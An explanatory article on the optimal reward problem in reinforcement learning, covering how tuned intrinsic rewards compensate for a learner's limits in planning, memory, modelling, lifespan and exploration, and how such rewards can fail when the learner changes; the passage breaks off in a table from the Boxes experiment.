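# Why the best intrinsic reward depends on the learner's limits, and what happens when the learner improves

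## Learners, rewards and the search for the best reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal called the reward. Researchers usually take the reward as given, such as a point for winning a chess game, and work on improving the learning program. In the optimal reward problem, the learning program stays fixed, and the designer or a computer search looks for the reward that makes it do best at the task. The best reward often differs from the task score, and it differs from one learning program to the next.

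### How a reinforcement learner works

The learner (most papers say "agent") acts in an environment one time step at a time. At each step it is in some state, a description of its situation that contains everything relevant to what happens next, such as the position of all the pieces on a board. It picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, possibly partly by chance, and the learner receives a reward, which is a single number. Researchers call this setting a Markov decision process. In many real settings, the learner observes only part of the situation and would have to remember earlier observations to work out the rest.

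A policy is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state. Since an action may lead to reward only much later, most learners also estimate a value function, which assigns to each state the total reward the learner can expect from there on. A state can give no reward but have a high value, such as an empty corridor that leads to food. Learners commonly discount future reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away counts only γ to the power t as much as the same reward now. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

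One widely used learning rule, Q-learning, keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a: the discounted reward that the learner expects if it takes a in s and then acts as well as it can. After each step, which brings a reward r and a new state s′, the learner corrects one entry:

    new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · (highest Q available in s′) ]

The learning rate α sets how far each new experience shifts the old estimate. The learner usually takes the action with the highest Q, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one to keep exploring. Learning is slow because each trip along a path extends a reward's effect on the estimates about one step further back. Food at the end of a ten-step corridor therefore affects the choice at the entrance only after about ten trips.

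Other learners build a model of the environment and use it to plan before acting. A simple learner of this kind counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state, and treats those frequencies as the transition probabilities. A learner that plans one step ahead compares only immediate rewards. One that plans d steps ahead considers all the rewards it predicts within d steps, so it cannot distinguish two routes whose rewards differ only after that.

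### The score and the reward

Usually, one reward function both measures how well the learner is doing and drives its learning. Sorg (2011) argues in a doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem*, that designers gain by separating these roles. The designer judges the learner's behaviour by the objective reward, while the learner tries to maximise the internal reward. Sorg gives the example of a designer who wants a chess program to win as often as possible. Feedback is very sparse because each game gives only one result, so it may help to reward the program for taking the opponent's queen as well, even though the designer does not care about queens. This bonus is an intrinsic reward, which is an internal reward for an event that does not itself count towards the objective.

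The designer can choose the reward because it is part of the machine. When an animal eats, the food comes from the world, but the reward signal arises in the animal's own nervous system and depends on whether the animal is hungry. In an artificial learner, somebody has to build the component that turns observations into a reward.

The other case is evolution. Animals are born with rewards for food, warmth and sex, and apparently for play and exploration too, while natural selection favors reproductive success, or fitness. Animals whose rewards led them to leave more offspring passed those rewards on, without anyone choosing them. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, first stated the optimal reward problem in these evolutionary terms, and Sorg applied it to engineering, replacing fitness with the designer's objective.

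Fear of snakes is an example of an inborn reward that does not track the objective exactly. Sorg takes it from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. Many people stay afraid of a snake even after someone has told them that it is harmless. This looks irrational, but people are poor at telling snake species apart, and a person who learns from a bite that a snake is venomous may die. Fearing all snakes made up for this weakness. A reward or penalty that helps only because the learner lacks some ability is a compensating reward.

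### The optimal reward problem

The 2009 paper defined the problem in words. The following year Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wrote it as a formula. It needs a learner A, with every detail of its design settled, and a set R of candidate internal rewards that A is able to compute from what it has observed and done. It also needs a probability distribution P over the environments in which A might find itself, and an objective score F, which assigns a number to a complete life history h. In slightly simplified notation:

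    r*(A) = argmax over r in R of  E[ F(h) ],
            where M is drawn from P, and h is the life of A, using r, in M

Learner A receives the reward r and lives a whole life in an environment M drawn from P, and that life is scored. E is the expected value, meaning the average of these scores over many environments and lives. "Argmax" selects the candidate reward with the highest average, which is the optimal reward r*(A). Sorg uses a single environment instead of a distribution. This is equivalent, because a single environment can start by choosing at random among the environments in the distribution.

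F covers the learner's entire life, including the early period when it behaves clumsily. A reward that would lead to perfect behaviour in the long run can therefore score lower than one that quickly leads to decent behaviour. The discount factor is part of A, not F. In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, the learners discount future reward at 0.99 per step, while F is simply the amount of food eaten, early or late. So even a learner whose internal reward copies the objective reward tries to maximise a slightly different quantity from F.

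The solution depends on A because a reward affects the score only through the behaviour that a particular learner develops in response to it. The same r produces different behaviour and different scores in a different learner, so the ranking of the candidates can change, including which one is best. In the chess example, a program that looks two moves ahead almost never finds a win within its search, and the bonus at least steers it towards strong positions. A program able to calculate every game to its end would not need this guidance, and a large enough bonus could lead it to take a queen instead of playing a quiet move that wins. For this reason Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, define the optimal intrinsic reward for a specific combination of learner and environment, on the ground that all learners in practice have limits of computation, representation or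 data. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that designers should often give a limited learner goals that differ from their own, and should choose those goals based on its limits. They support this with simulated foragers whose planning, memory or model falls short, and they conjecture that a learner without limits would gain nothing from a separate reward.

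The formula brings a guarantee with it. Write S(A, r) for the expected objective score of learner A with internal reward r, and suppose that the objective reward, r_obj, is one of the candidates in R. Then

    S(A, r*(A)) ≥ S(A, r_obj)

because r*(A) has the highest score of any candidate and r_obj is a candidate. Nothing more is needed for the proof. It holds however crude the learner is, and Sorg notes that it holds even when learner and designer add up rewards differently, for instance with and without discounting. Leaving r_obj out of R would break it, but that is easy to avoid.

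The guarantee also has three limits. It concerns an average, so the optimal reward may do worse than the objective reward in a particular environment. It allows the two rewards to tie, so only experiments can show how much there is to gain. It assumes a perfect search, but real searches try a finite grid of rewards and estimate each score by simulation, so the reward that scores highest may do so partly by luck.

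### Two nested searches

Finding the best reward involves learning nested inside a search. The outer search compares rewards across many lifetimes. Within each lifetime, the reward stays fixed while the learner builds its value function and policy.

An experiment in the 2009 paper illustrates the division. The learner, which uses Q-learning, lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid that barriers divide into four rooms. One corner holds food and another holds water, in locations that vary between lives but stay fixed within each life. Each meal adds one to the score. Water adds nothing, but a thirsty learner cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at every step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigns a number to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They simulated each function in many sampled environments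 with several settings of the learning rate α and the exploration rate ε, and judged it by its average score at the settings that suited it best.

The best reward was high when the learner had just eaten. It also penalized thirst: a hungry learner received −0.05 per step if it was thirsty and −0.01 if it was not, a difference of 0.04. Every reward that beat the best purely hunger-based one included some penalty for thirst, and the score peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. Larger penalties lowered the score because they made relieving thirst so attractive that the learner ate too seldom. A small penalty probably helps because Q-learning is slow. The penalty makes drinking immediately rewarding, whereas without it the learner discovers that water is useful only after the value of food has spread back, over repeated visits, along the whole path between the two corners.

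The candidate rewards in this search depended only on hunger and thirst, so none could encode where the water was. The learner stored that location in its Q-table, and the policy that Singh and colleagues display for one learner takes it up and down the corridor between its food and its water. The reward did encode that water is worth having, which was true in every environment. Singh and colleagues had hypothesized that, in general, the outer search will store in the reward the regularities that all environments share, and inner learning will store in the value function the facts about the learner's particular environment.

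Psychologists had made much the same distinction in animals, between rewards and learned values. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food or safety. Learned attractions also fade unless the original reward keeps following them, but the attraction of exploring does not fade. This evidence counts against an older theory that curiosity is a learned value, acquired through such experience. Singh and colleagues therefore treat curiosity as part of the reward, which evolution shaped. They regard the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic reward as one of degree, and they class the thirst term as extrinsic.

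The learner also stays the same in every environment, so its learning rule, memory and exploration habits are regularities that the outer search can exploit. Singh and colleagues hypothesize that the optimal reward reflects interactions between the environments and the structure of the learner. A tuned reward, meaning an internal reward that a search has found for one learner and one range of environments, therefore contains information about both, with no way to tell from the reward alone which information is about which. For example, the penalty of 0.04 for thirst reflects a fact about water and probably also the speed of Q-learning.

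This conflicts with a familiar rule of reinforcement learning, that a reward should specify what the designer wants and leave the learner to find out how to get it. Hand-written hints do tend to go wrong. Sorg recounts an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained a learner to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and added a small bonus for riding towards it. The learner rode in circles until they also punished riding away. Singh and colleagues accept the rule as a caution against adding hints by intuition, but they argue that good rewards containing such hints exist and that finding them takes an extensive search.

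### Reward in the brain and in brain-like AGI

Evolution has run an outer search of this kind on the human brain. *Two subsystems* (last revised January 2026), a post in Steven Byrnes's series on the safety of brain-like AGI, divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. Its output is useless at first, and it learns everything within a lifetime. The Steering Subsystem, essentially the hypothalamus and the brainstem, holds what the genome specifies in advance and, among other things, sends reward signals to the Learning Subsystem. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI with the broad competence of a human being. A brain-like AGI would reach that competence in the same way, with a large learning system and a built-in reward function. Its programmers could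 write any reward function. They could imitate human social drives, the built-in rewards that depend on other people, if someone works out how those drives function in the brain.

Such a machine might well learn faster than a human, remember more and plan further ahead. Let A be the learner for which a search found the reward, and B a more capable learner. The guarantee that r*(A) scores at least as well as the objective reward applies only to A, but S(B, r*(A)) may be higher than S(B, r_obj) or far lower.

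## Rewards that make up for short planning, poor memory or a faulty model

The clearest evidence that the best reward depends on the learner comes from worlds small enough to check by hand. Sorg and colleagues ran four experiments with a simulated bird that hunts for worms. In each one they took an ability away from the bird, searched by computer for a reward built from a few terms that might make up for the loss, and compared the result with the objective reward. The bird plans before every move, using a model it learns by counting. In the first experiment it plans too few steps ahead. In the second it can neither see the worm from a distance nor remember where it has looked. In the third and fourth its model cannot represent one part of the world.

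### Planning too few steps ahead

The first world is a three-by-three grid. Each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right, and the bird can change rows only in the left-hand column. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. The bird can move in four directions or eat, and its moves never fail. When it eats the worm, a new one immediately appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, chosen at random. The bird observes its own position, the worm's position and whether it is hungry. Eating makes it full for one step. The objective reward is 1 in that step and 0 in all others, so the score is the average number of worms eaten per step.

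The longest trip, from the end of the top corridor to the end of the bottom one, takes eight steps: six to move, one to eat, and one in which the bird is full and the reward arrives. A bird that plans eight steps ahead can always plan a route to the worm. One that plans three steps ahead can do so only from the worm's square or a neighboring one. Anywhere else, it predicts the same value for all its actions and picks among them at random until it happens to come near a worm.

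Sorg and colleagues let the search choose the two weights, β_E and β_c, in this reward:

    reward = β_E · [1 if the bird is full, otherwise 0] + β_c · [1 − 1/c]

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The second term, the recency bonus, is 0 when c is 1, 0.5 when c is 2 and 0.9 when c is 10, and it approaches 1 as c grows. With a positive β_c, the bird earns a reward for actions it has not taken lately, so it has a reason to prefer one action to another even when no worm is within reach of its planning. Sorg and colleagues expected the bird to tour the grid systematically instead of wandering at random. While it plans, the bird treats the current bonuses as fixed. It recomputes them after every real step, so a bonus disappears once the bird has collected it and then slowly grows back.

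Multiplying both weights by the same positive number does not change the bird's behavior, because the bird only compares actions with one another. The search therefore only had to cover the ratios and signs of the weights. Sorg and colleagues ran it separately for each planning depth from 0 to 9 and scored each candidate over 10,000 steps. They then tested the winner and the objective reward again, with 200 runs of 200,000 steps for each, in case the winner had just been lucky in the search.

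The tuned reward did not help at depth 0, because a bird that does not plan never uses its reward and acts at random. It did not help from depth 8 upwards either, because the objective reward already leads to the best possible behavior. Between these depths the gains were large. At some depths, a bird with the tuned reward ate as much as a bird that used the objective reward and planned at least two steps deeper.

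Sorg and colleagues suggest that other limits on the learner and other worlds will show the same pattern, with the largest gain at some intermediate level of ability. The reasoning about the lowest and highest levels of ability is general, but the large gains in between were observed for only one limit in one world.

The gain also depends on which rewards the search can choose from. Sorg repeated the experiment on a slightly different grid, where moves fail one time in ten, using a method that adjusts the reward while the bird is alive. In one version, the reward was a table with a separate adjustable number for each of the 324 combinations of observation and action. Even birds that planned only one step ahead then approached the best possible score. A version with a few recency terms fell short at planning depths below four, but at depths of four to six it came close to the best score sooner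 than the table did. A table of that size can in effect store the right move for every situation, so the bird hardly needs to plan. With only a few general terms, the bird has to find the route itself, so those terms work well only if it plans far enough ahead.

### A worm that the learner cannot see

The second experiment keeps the corridors and the recency bonus and gives the bird unlimited planning depth. The bird now notices the worm only when both are on the same square, and it has no record of where it has looked. Its model treats the current observation (its position, its hunger and whether there is a worm on its square) as the complete state of the world, so it cannot infer that a corridor it has checked since its last meal is empty.

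In 2010, Singh and colleagues published a very similar experiment with the same grid, hidden worm and reward terms, but with lives of 10,000 steps. The search found the same weights in both experiments.

| Learner | Weight on eating | Weight on recency | Worms per step over 200,000 steps (Sorg and colleagues) | Worms per life of 10,000 steps (Singh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 | 60.5 |
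| Objective reward | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 | 1.1 |
| Tuned reward | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 | 408.7 |
| Remembers where it has looked | – | – | 0.1153 | – |

The last row shows a learner that keeps a record of the corridors it has checked since its last meal and uses it to plan. It eats a worm about every 8.7 steps. A hand calculation gives the same figure for a bird that checks the other two corridors in turn. The bird with the tuned reward reaches 65 per cent of that rate with no such record in its model.

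Over 200,000 steps, the bird with the objective reward eats fewer than two worms, while one that acts at random eats about 1,200. Its first meal traps it. Until then, no action has any predicted value, so the bird wanders. Afterwards, its model contains one place where a worm has turned up, say the end of the top corridor, and predicts that going there will sometimes lead to another. The bird keeps going back, but that corridor is certain to be empty, because a new worm never appears where the last one was and stays in place until the bird eats it. Each failure lowers the predicted chance of food there without bringing it to zero, and the model predicts no food anywhere else. Singh and colleagues describe the model as hallucinating food. A bird that acts at random does not use the model, so this error cannot trap it.

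Planning further ahead does not help, because the plans use the wrong model. When Sorg repeated the hidden-worm experiment in the thesis, birds that kept the objective reward did worse planning several steps ahead than looking only one step ahead.

The two sets of results agree closely for random action, since 0.0060 worms per step comes to 60 in 10,000 steps. They also agree for the objective reward if the bird eats about one worm early in life and almost nothing after that. They differ more for the tuned reward, where 408.7 worms per life is 0.041 per step, little more than half the 0.0745 in the long runs. The gap may come from a slow start, which lowers the average more in a short life, or from some small difference between the two programs. In both experiments the tuned reward beats random action, by a factor of about seven in the short lives and twelve in the long runs.

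The bird earns 0.147 for eating a worm, the only thing that counts towards the score, but 0.49 for repeating an action that it last took in the same state two steps ago. Sorg explains that the recency bonus has to be large enough both to get the bird to explore and to outweigh the false predictions of food nearby. The weight on eating cannot be zero, however, since the bird would then eat only when it had not tried eating lately. Singh and colleagues compare the resulting behavior to a depth-first search, which follows each branch to its end before turning to the next.

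The recency bonus also supplies some of the memory that the bird lacks. To compute it, the machine has to record when the bird last took each action in each state. This record is not part of the model, but the planner uses bonuses computed from it before every move. Singh and colleagues therefore describe recency as a feature of the learner's internal environment, meaning the parts of the machine or animal outside the component that learns.

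### Bonuses for networks with and without memory

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) seems at first to contradict the worm experiment. The study combined exploration bonuses with six kinds of neural network, five with some form of memory and one without. The main bonus rewards the learner for observations unlike those it has already met in the same attempt at the task. In one of the test worlds, an invisible safe path crosses a grid, and every step off the path sends the learner back to the start. The learner has to find the path by trial and error and remember it.

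Without the bonus, the five networks with memory reached the goal in 14 to 20 per cent of attempts. With the bonus, the best two rose to 56 and 63 per cent, while two older designs hardly improved. The network without memory fell from 6 per cent to almost zero. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that exploration and memory are complements, because a bonus leads the learner to the information it needs, but the learner must have memory to use that information to succeed.

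Part of the difference lies in the tasks. In the worm world, the bird can find the food by touring the corridors, and it only needs to remember where it has been. On the invisible path, each attempt depends on details from earlier ones. The bonus also works differently. Malegaonkar and colleagues use it only to train the network, which then chooses its moves from its observations and whatever memory it has, so a network without memory cannot tell which squares are new when it chooses. The bird, by contrast, checks the current bonus for every action before it moves.

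Malegaonkar and colleagues also gave every network the same bonus weight, 0.03, whereas the optimal reward problem requires a separate search for each learner. Such a search would have ruled out this bonus for the network without memory, which did better with no bonus. For two of the networks with memory, they varied the weight over a tenfold range. As the weight rose, the weaker network's success rate drifted down from 17.5 to 13.3 per cent, while the stronger network's climbed from 30 to 47.5 per cent. The two networks differed only in memory design, but the best reward was different for each.

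In another of their worlds, the learner has to look at an object near the start and remember it at a distant junction, where guessing succeeds half the time. With the bonus, the network without memory scored at chance, but three networks that had been stuck at chance rose to between 91 and 98 per cent. The network that did best without the bonus, at 86 per cent, gained nothing from it. Sorg and colleagues found a similar pattern across planning depths, although the six designs here cannot be ranked simply from weak to strong.

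The effect of an exploration bonus also depends on the rest of the reward. In the world with the invisible path, Malegaonkar and colleagues tried a reward of 0.1 for each step forward along the path. With this reward, adding the exploration bonus lowered the scores of four of the five networks with memory. They also tried a tiny penalty for each step off the path. The penalty leaves the best policy unchanged, since a learner that knows the path never incurs it. But all six networks ended with no successes, because they learned to stay on squares they already knew to be safe. Adding the bonus restored the better networks to about their previous level.

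### Places that the model predicts badly

In the third experiment, the bird can see the worm again and plans without a depth limit, but its model is faulty. The worm lies in the top right or bottom right corner of the grid, and each new one appears in the other corner. Moves now fail one time in ten and take the bird in a random direction. The middle of the grid has a dark room of two squares, which the bird's position sensor cannot tell apart. The model assumes that the bird's next position depends only on its sensed position and its action, but inside the dark room it also depends on which square the bird is on, and therefore on which side it entered. Because the model mixes the two cases together, it predicts that the bird will sometimes come out on the other side. With the objective reward, the bird therefore keeps entering and leaving the dark room on the same side.

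The fourth experiment puts the same bird in a world called Windy, which has a large fan in the bottom middle square instead of a dark room. The wind always blows away from the worm. On the fan's square, the bird's moves fail 95 per cent of the time and the wind pushes it back. In the bird's model, its movements do not depend on where the worm is, so the model averages over winds in both directions and underestimates the resistance on the way to food. With the objective reward, the bird tries to push through the fan's square, although the long way round is quicker.

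For both worlds, Sorg and colleagues gave the search three reward terms. One is for eating, and another measures the model's recent errors. For each possible outcome of an action, the bird records 1 if it occurred and 0 if not, then subtracts the probability that the model had assigned to it. It keeps a running average of these differences, giving each new one a weight of one tenth. The model-error term is the square of this average, averaged over the model's predictions of the bird's position, the worm's position and hunger.

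Chance events alone have little effect on this term. Suppose a move slips one time in ten and the model predicts exactly that rate. The difference for "slip" is then 0.9 in one case out of ten and −0.1 in the other nine, which averages to zero. The term grows only where outcomes keep differing from the prediction in the same direction. Sorg and colleagues made the bird's movements unreliable to test whether the reward could distinguish an unpredictable world from a wrong model.

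The last term is a bonus of 1/(n + 1) for an action that the bird has taken n times before in similar circumstances. A new learner has a poor model of its environment, and the bonus encourages it to collect the experience it needs to improve that model. The bonus shrinks each time the bird repeats the action and, unlike the recency bonus, never grows back.

In both worlds, the search produced a reward with a positive weight for eating, a heavy penalty for model error and a small bonus for unfamiliar actions. Sorg and colleagues then gave the bird in each world the reward tuned for the other world. They also tried a single reward with rounded weights in both worlds.

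| Reward | Weights (eating, model error, unfamiliar actions) | Dark Room, worms per step | Windy, worms per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random action) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Objective reward | 1, 0, 0 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Tuned for Dark Room | 0.267, −0.963, 0.047 | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Tuned for Windy | 0.219, −0.975, 0.048 | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded | 0.25, −1, 0.05 | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
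| Best policy that avoids the trouble spot | – | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The tuned reward closes about 99 per cent of the gap between the objective reward and the best policy in Dark Room, and 96 per cent in Windy. It leads the bird to walk around the trouble spot. The Dark Room figure overstates the gain a little, because the best policy in the last row also stays out of the dark room. Sorg notes that a learner with a proper memory would probably go through the room and eat more.

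Swapping the rewards made little difference to performance. In Dark Room, the reward tuned for Windy did as well as the one tuned for Dark Room, since the difference of 0.0001 is about the size of the measurement error. In Windy, the Dark Room reward still closed 91 per cent of the gap. Sorg and colleagues take this as a small, preliminary sign that rewards built from general terms can work in more than one world.

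The swap changed the environment but not the learner. In both worlds the bird has the same planner and the same kind of model, and it loses food at one spot where an assumption of the model fails. A reward that steers it away from places the model predicts badly compensates for this weakness wherever the spot is. The experiment on planning depth did not move a reward between learners either, because Sorg and colleagues tuned a new reward for every depth.

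Methods that learn from a fixed set of recorded data use a related penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its general form as the reward minus λ times the model's uncertainty, which these methods typically measure by how much several models disagree. In experiments with robots, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) reports that policies trained with a λ of 1.0 worked, while those trained with a λ of 0.5 or less scored well inside the learned model but failed badly on the real dynamics because they had exploited the model's errors.

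The two penalties respond to different faults. The uncertainty in these methods comes from a lack of data, whereas the dark room stays unpredictable however much data the bird collects. Several models that share the bird's wrong assumption would probably come to agree with one another, so a penalty for disagreement could miss the problem. Sorg's bird also receives a small bonus for trying unfamiliar places, because it can improve its model by visiting them. A learner with a fixed set of data cannot collect more, so it receives a penalty for them instead.

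A penalty of either kind helps only if it marks the places where the learner loses score. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) describes a mismatch in collision-avoidance tasks, where the model's uncertainty was high in open space but the danger lay at the edges of obstacles. No general result guarantees that uncertainty and danger will coincide. They do in Dark Room and Windy because Sorg and colleagues designed the worlds that way.

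The formulas also suggest what would happen to each reward if the bird improved, although Sorg and colleagues did not test this. If the bird in Dark Room learned to tell the two dark squares apart, its predictions would become correct and the model-error term would fall to about zero. The bonus for unfamiliar actions would fade with experience, leaving only the reward for eating, which is the objective reward multiplied by a constant. The recency bonus would not shrink as the bird's memory improved. A bird that began to remember which corridors it had checked would still earn far more for doing something it had not done lately than for eating a worm. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns in general that a persistent bonus may bias the learner away from the best policy. Persistence helps the bird without memory because the worm keeps moving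 and the search never ends, but it could lead a bird with memory into corridors that it already knows are empty.

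## Rewards that fit the learner's lifespan and way of exploring

The birds in the worm experiments could not plan far enough, remember enough or model their world correctly. A learner without these limits can still fall short if its life ends before it learns the best behavior, or if its random exploring keeps disrupting that behavior. Sorg studies both problems in a simulation called Fish-or-Bait. At some lifespans, the tuned reward punishes the learner for the event that adds most to its score.

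### Fish or bait

The world is a six-by-six grid with barriers. One corner on the right-hand side has an endless supply of worms, and the other has an endless supply of fish. The learner can move in four directions, pick up a worm, or eat. It can eat worms in the worm corner, but to eat a fish it has to reach the fish corner with a worm as bait. It can carry only one worm at a time, so if it chooses "eat" along the way, it eats the bait and has to go back for another. The objective reward is 0.04 for each worm and 1.0 for each fish, and the score is the total objective reward over the learner's life.

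The learner observes its position, whether it is carrying a worm, and whether it has just eaten a fish, a worm or nothing. These observations describe the state completely, so Q-learning would find the best behavior given enough time. The learner uses a learning rate of 0.1, takes a random action one time in ten, and starts with every estimate at 0.

Each candidate reward assigns a number to each of the three conditions (just ate a fish, just ate a worm, neither). Sorg tried 39 values between −1 and 1 for each number, giving about 59,000 combinations, and repeated the search for 50 lifespans from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

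As a baseline, Sorg gave the same learner the objective reward plus a constant c, choosing the best c for each lifespan. The constant doesn't change how the actions rank, but it changes how the learner explores. An extra reward of c at every step adds c/(1 − γ), here 100c, to the true value of every action. If c is negative, the starting estimates of 0 are too high, so each action the learner tries turns out worse than estimated and the learner moves on to untried ones. Researchers call this optimistic initialization. The baseline therefore already includes the exploration benefit that a constant can provide.

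| Lifespan in steps | Tuned reward for a worm | Tuned reward for a fish | Main food with the tuned reward | Main food with the objective reward plus the best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12,000 | small positive | none | worms | worms |
| 12,000 to 25,000 | large positive | large negative | worms | worms |
| 26,000 to about 40,000 | large negative | large positive | fish | worms |
| Above about 40,000 | large negative | large positive | fish | fish |

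In the shortest lives, the learner has no time to learn to fish, so it needs only a small reward for eating worms. The reward for fish hardly matters, because the learner almost never catches one. In lives of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, it could learn to fish but would die before the better food made up for the time spent learning, so the penalty for eating fish keeps it from trying. From 26,000 steps onwards, fishing is worth learning, and the penalty for eating worms makes the learner save them for bait.

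The objective gives a fish 25 times the value of a worm, but the best reward for a learner that lives 20,000 steps ranks the worm above the fish. Sorg concludes that the best reward need not preserve the designer's order of preference. No choice of c could produce this reversal, because adding a constant never changes the order.

### What the wrong lifespan costs

Some arithmetic explains where the switch falls. Suppose that eating worms brings b points per step almost from the start, and that fishing brings r points per step after L steps of learning. In a life of T steps, fishing is better when

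    r · (T − L) > b · T

Sorg reports that the learner with the fishing reward needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish and overtakes the worm-eater by step 26,000. Putting L = 12,000 and T = 26,000 into the formula gives r ≈ 1.86b, so fishing yields a little less than twice as much per step as eating worms.

With the objective reward, the learner switches to fish only once its lifespan reaches about 40,000 steps. At the same r, this corresponds to a learning time of about 18,500 steps, 6,500 more than with the tuned reward. If the worm-eater eats at nearly every step, b is about 0.04 and r about 0.074, so 6,500 steps of fishing yield about 480 points. This is close to the tuned reward's lead of about 450 points, which Sorg measured at all lifespans above 40,000. In these long lives, the learner ends up fishing with either reward, but it starts sooner with the tuned one.

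Sorg also let two learners run for 50,000 steps, one with the reward tuned for 25,000 steps and the other with the reward tuned for 26,000. The first quickly finds the worms and stays there, eating at a constant rate. The second earns little for about 12,000 steps and then gains steadily at a higher rate by fishing. On the estimates above, the worm-eater would have at most 2,000 points after 50,000 steps and the fisher about 2,800, so the reward tuned for the shorter life lowers the long-lived learner's score by nearly 30 per cent. The long-lived learner would do better even with the objective reward, which would leave it only about 450 points behind the fisher. In symbols, S(B, r*(A)) is lower than S(B, r_obj), where A is the short-lived learner and B the long-lived one.

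Living longer does not solve the problem, because the worm-eater is already doing what its reward favors. Its loss would approach 46 per cent in a very long life. Giving the fishing reward to a learner with little time is a worse mistake. If that learner dies at 12,000 steps, it has eaten almost nothing, while a worm-eater could have collected up to 480 points.

The two rewards are near opposites, although the lifespans they suit differ by only 1,000 steps. They score almost the same at the lifespan where the best reward switches from one to the other, so a search that chose the wrong one there would lose very little unless the learner continued for longer.

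Sorg notes that the lifespan can count as part of the designer's objective or as part of the environment. Singh and colleagues instead list a short lifespan among the learner's limits that intrinsic rewards make up for. This choice doesn't affect the search, which scores each candidate reward over whole lifetimes of the given length.

### The same switch without a reward search

A sharp change with lifespan also appears when the outer search shapes the learner's strategy directly. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) trained neural networks over many simulated lives. Each network's weights stay fixed within a life, so its internal activity holds anything it learns during that life. In one task, the network moves through a maze with three rewards. The smallest is always in the same place, the medium one is in one of five places, and the largest is in one of eleven. After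 reaching any of them, the network returns to the start and can set out again.

Networks trained for short lifespans always walked straight to the small, safe reward. Those trained for longer lifespans first searched for the middle reward, and those trained for the longest searched for the largest. Lange and Sprekeler then tested networks at lifespans other than the one they had trained for. Reward per step fell as the gap between the training and test lifespans grew, whether the test lifespan was shorter or longer.

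They worked out the reason in a simpler task with two choices. One always gives a reward of 0. The other has an average reward that differs from life to life, with a mean of −1 across lives. In a life of T tries, trying the uncertain choice n times loses n points on average, and what the learner finds out can help only in the remaining T − n tries. Below a certain lifespan, the best strategy is to never try it. Near that lifespan, 1,000 networks trained from different random starting points split into a group that never tried the uncertain choice and a group that explored and learned. The two strategies score about equally there, as worm-eating and fishing do at 26,000 steps.

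If the best learning signal depends on the learner's lifespan, telling the learner how long it has left should help. Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* with learned objective functions. These are neural networks that determine how the learner changes its policy after each experience, so they replace a hand-written learning rule rather than the reward. One version also received the total length of training and the fraction completed. On grid worlds not used in the search for the objective function, this version finished with higher scores than the one without this information at every training length tested.

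The outcome also depended on the outer search method. A common method follows a learning rule's effect through only a short stretch of training, because computing it over a whole life takes too much memory. This method failed to find rules that use the information about time, but an evolutionary search that judged each rule by the score at the end of the learner's life succeeded. A reward search that scored its learners over less than their real lifespan would probably fail in a similar way. In Fish-or-Bait, simulating lives of 25,000 steps would lead to a reward for worms, however long the real learner would live.

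### Random exploration moves the switch

Sorg repeated the Fish-or-Bait search with different exploration rates. The more often the learner acts at random, the longer its life has to be before the tuned reward favors fish.

A learner carrying a worm to the fish may eat its bait by accident, because it sometimes acts at random. Eating is one of its six actions, so at an exploration rate of 0.1 this happens about once in 60 steps. On a ten-step walk, the learner would lose its bait about 15 per cent of the time, and at a rate of 0.5 it would do so more than half the time. It avoids this risk if it stays in the worm corner and eats there.

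Two learners with the same lifespan and learning rule can therefore need opposite rewards. In a life of 26,000 steps, a learner that explores one time in ten does best with a penalty for eating worms, while one that explores much more often does best with a reward for eating them. A designer who later made the second learner explore as rarely as the first would also have to reverse its reward, even though the fish, the worms and the score stayed the same.

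### Paying for open boxes before there is any food

In Fish-or-Bait, food is available from the first step. Singh and colleagues designed another experiment, Boxes, in which the tuned reward has to prepare the learner for food that does not exist yet. The learner again uses Q-learning, on a six-by-six grid with four rooms. Two of the four corners hold boxes, whose locations are fixed within a life but vary between lives. A closed box always contains food. When the learner opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the learner can eat the food only during that step. The box then opens fully and the food escapes. An open box closes again with a probability of 0.1 at every step.

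Singh and colleagues ran the experiment under two feeding conditions and scored the learner by the number of meals it ate. In the constant condition, the learner lives for 10,000 steps and food is available throughout. In the step condition, it lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000. They tried 54,000 rewards, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and the state of the boxes, regardless of the learner's position.

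For comparison, they also picked the best reward from those that depend only on whether the learner has just eaten. These are versions of the objective reward with different constants. Singh and colleagues give the numbers for both conditions:

| Situation | Constant condition, best reward | Constant condition, best objective reward | Step condition, best reward | Step condition, best objective reward |
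|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
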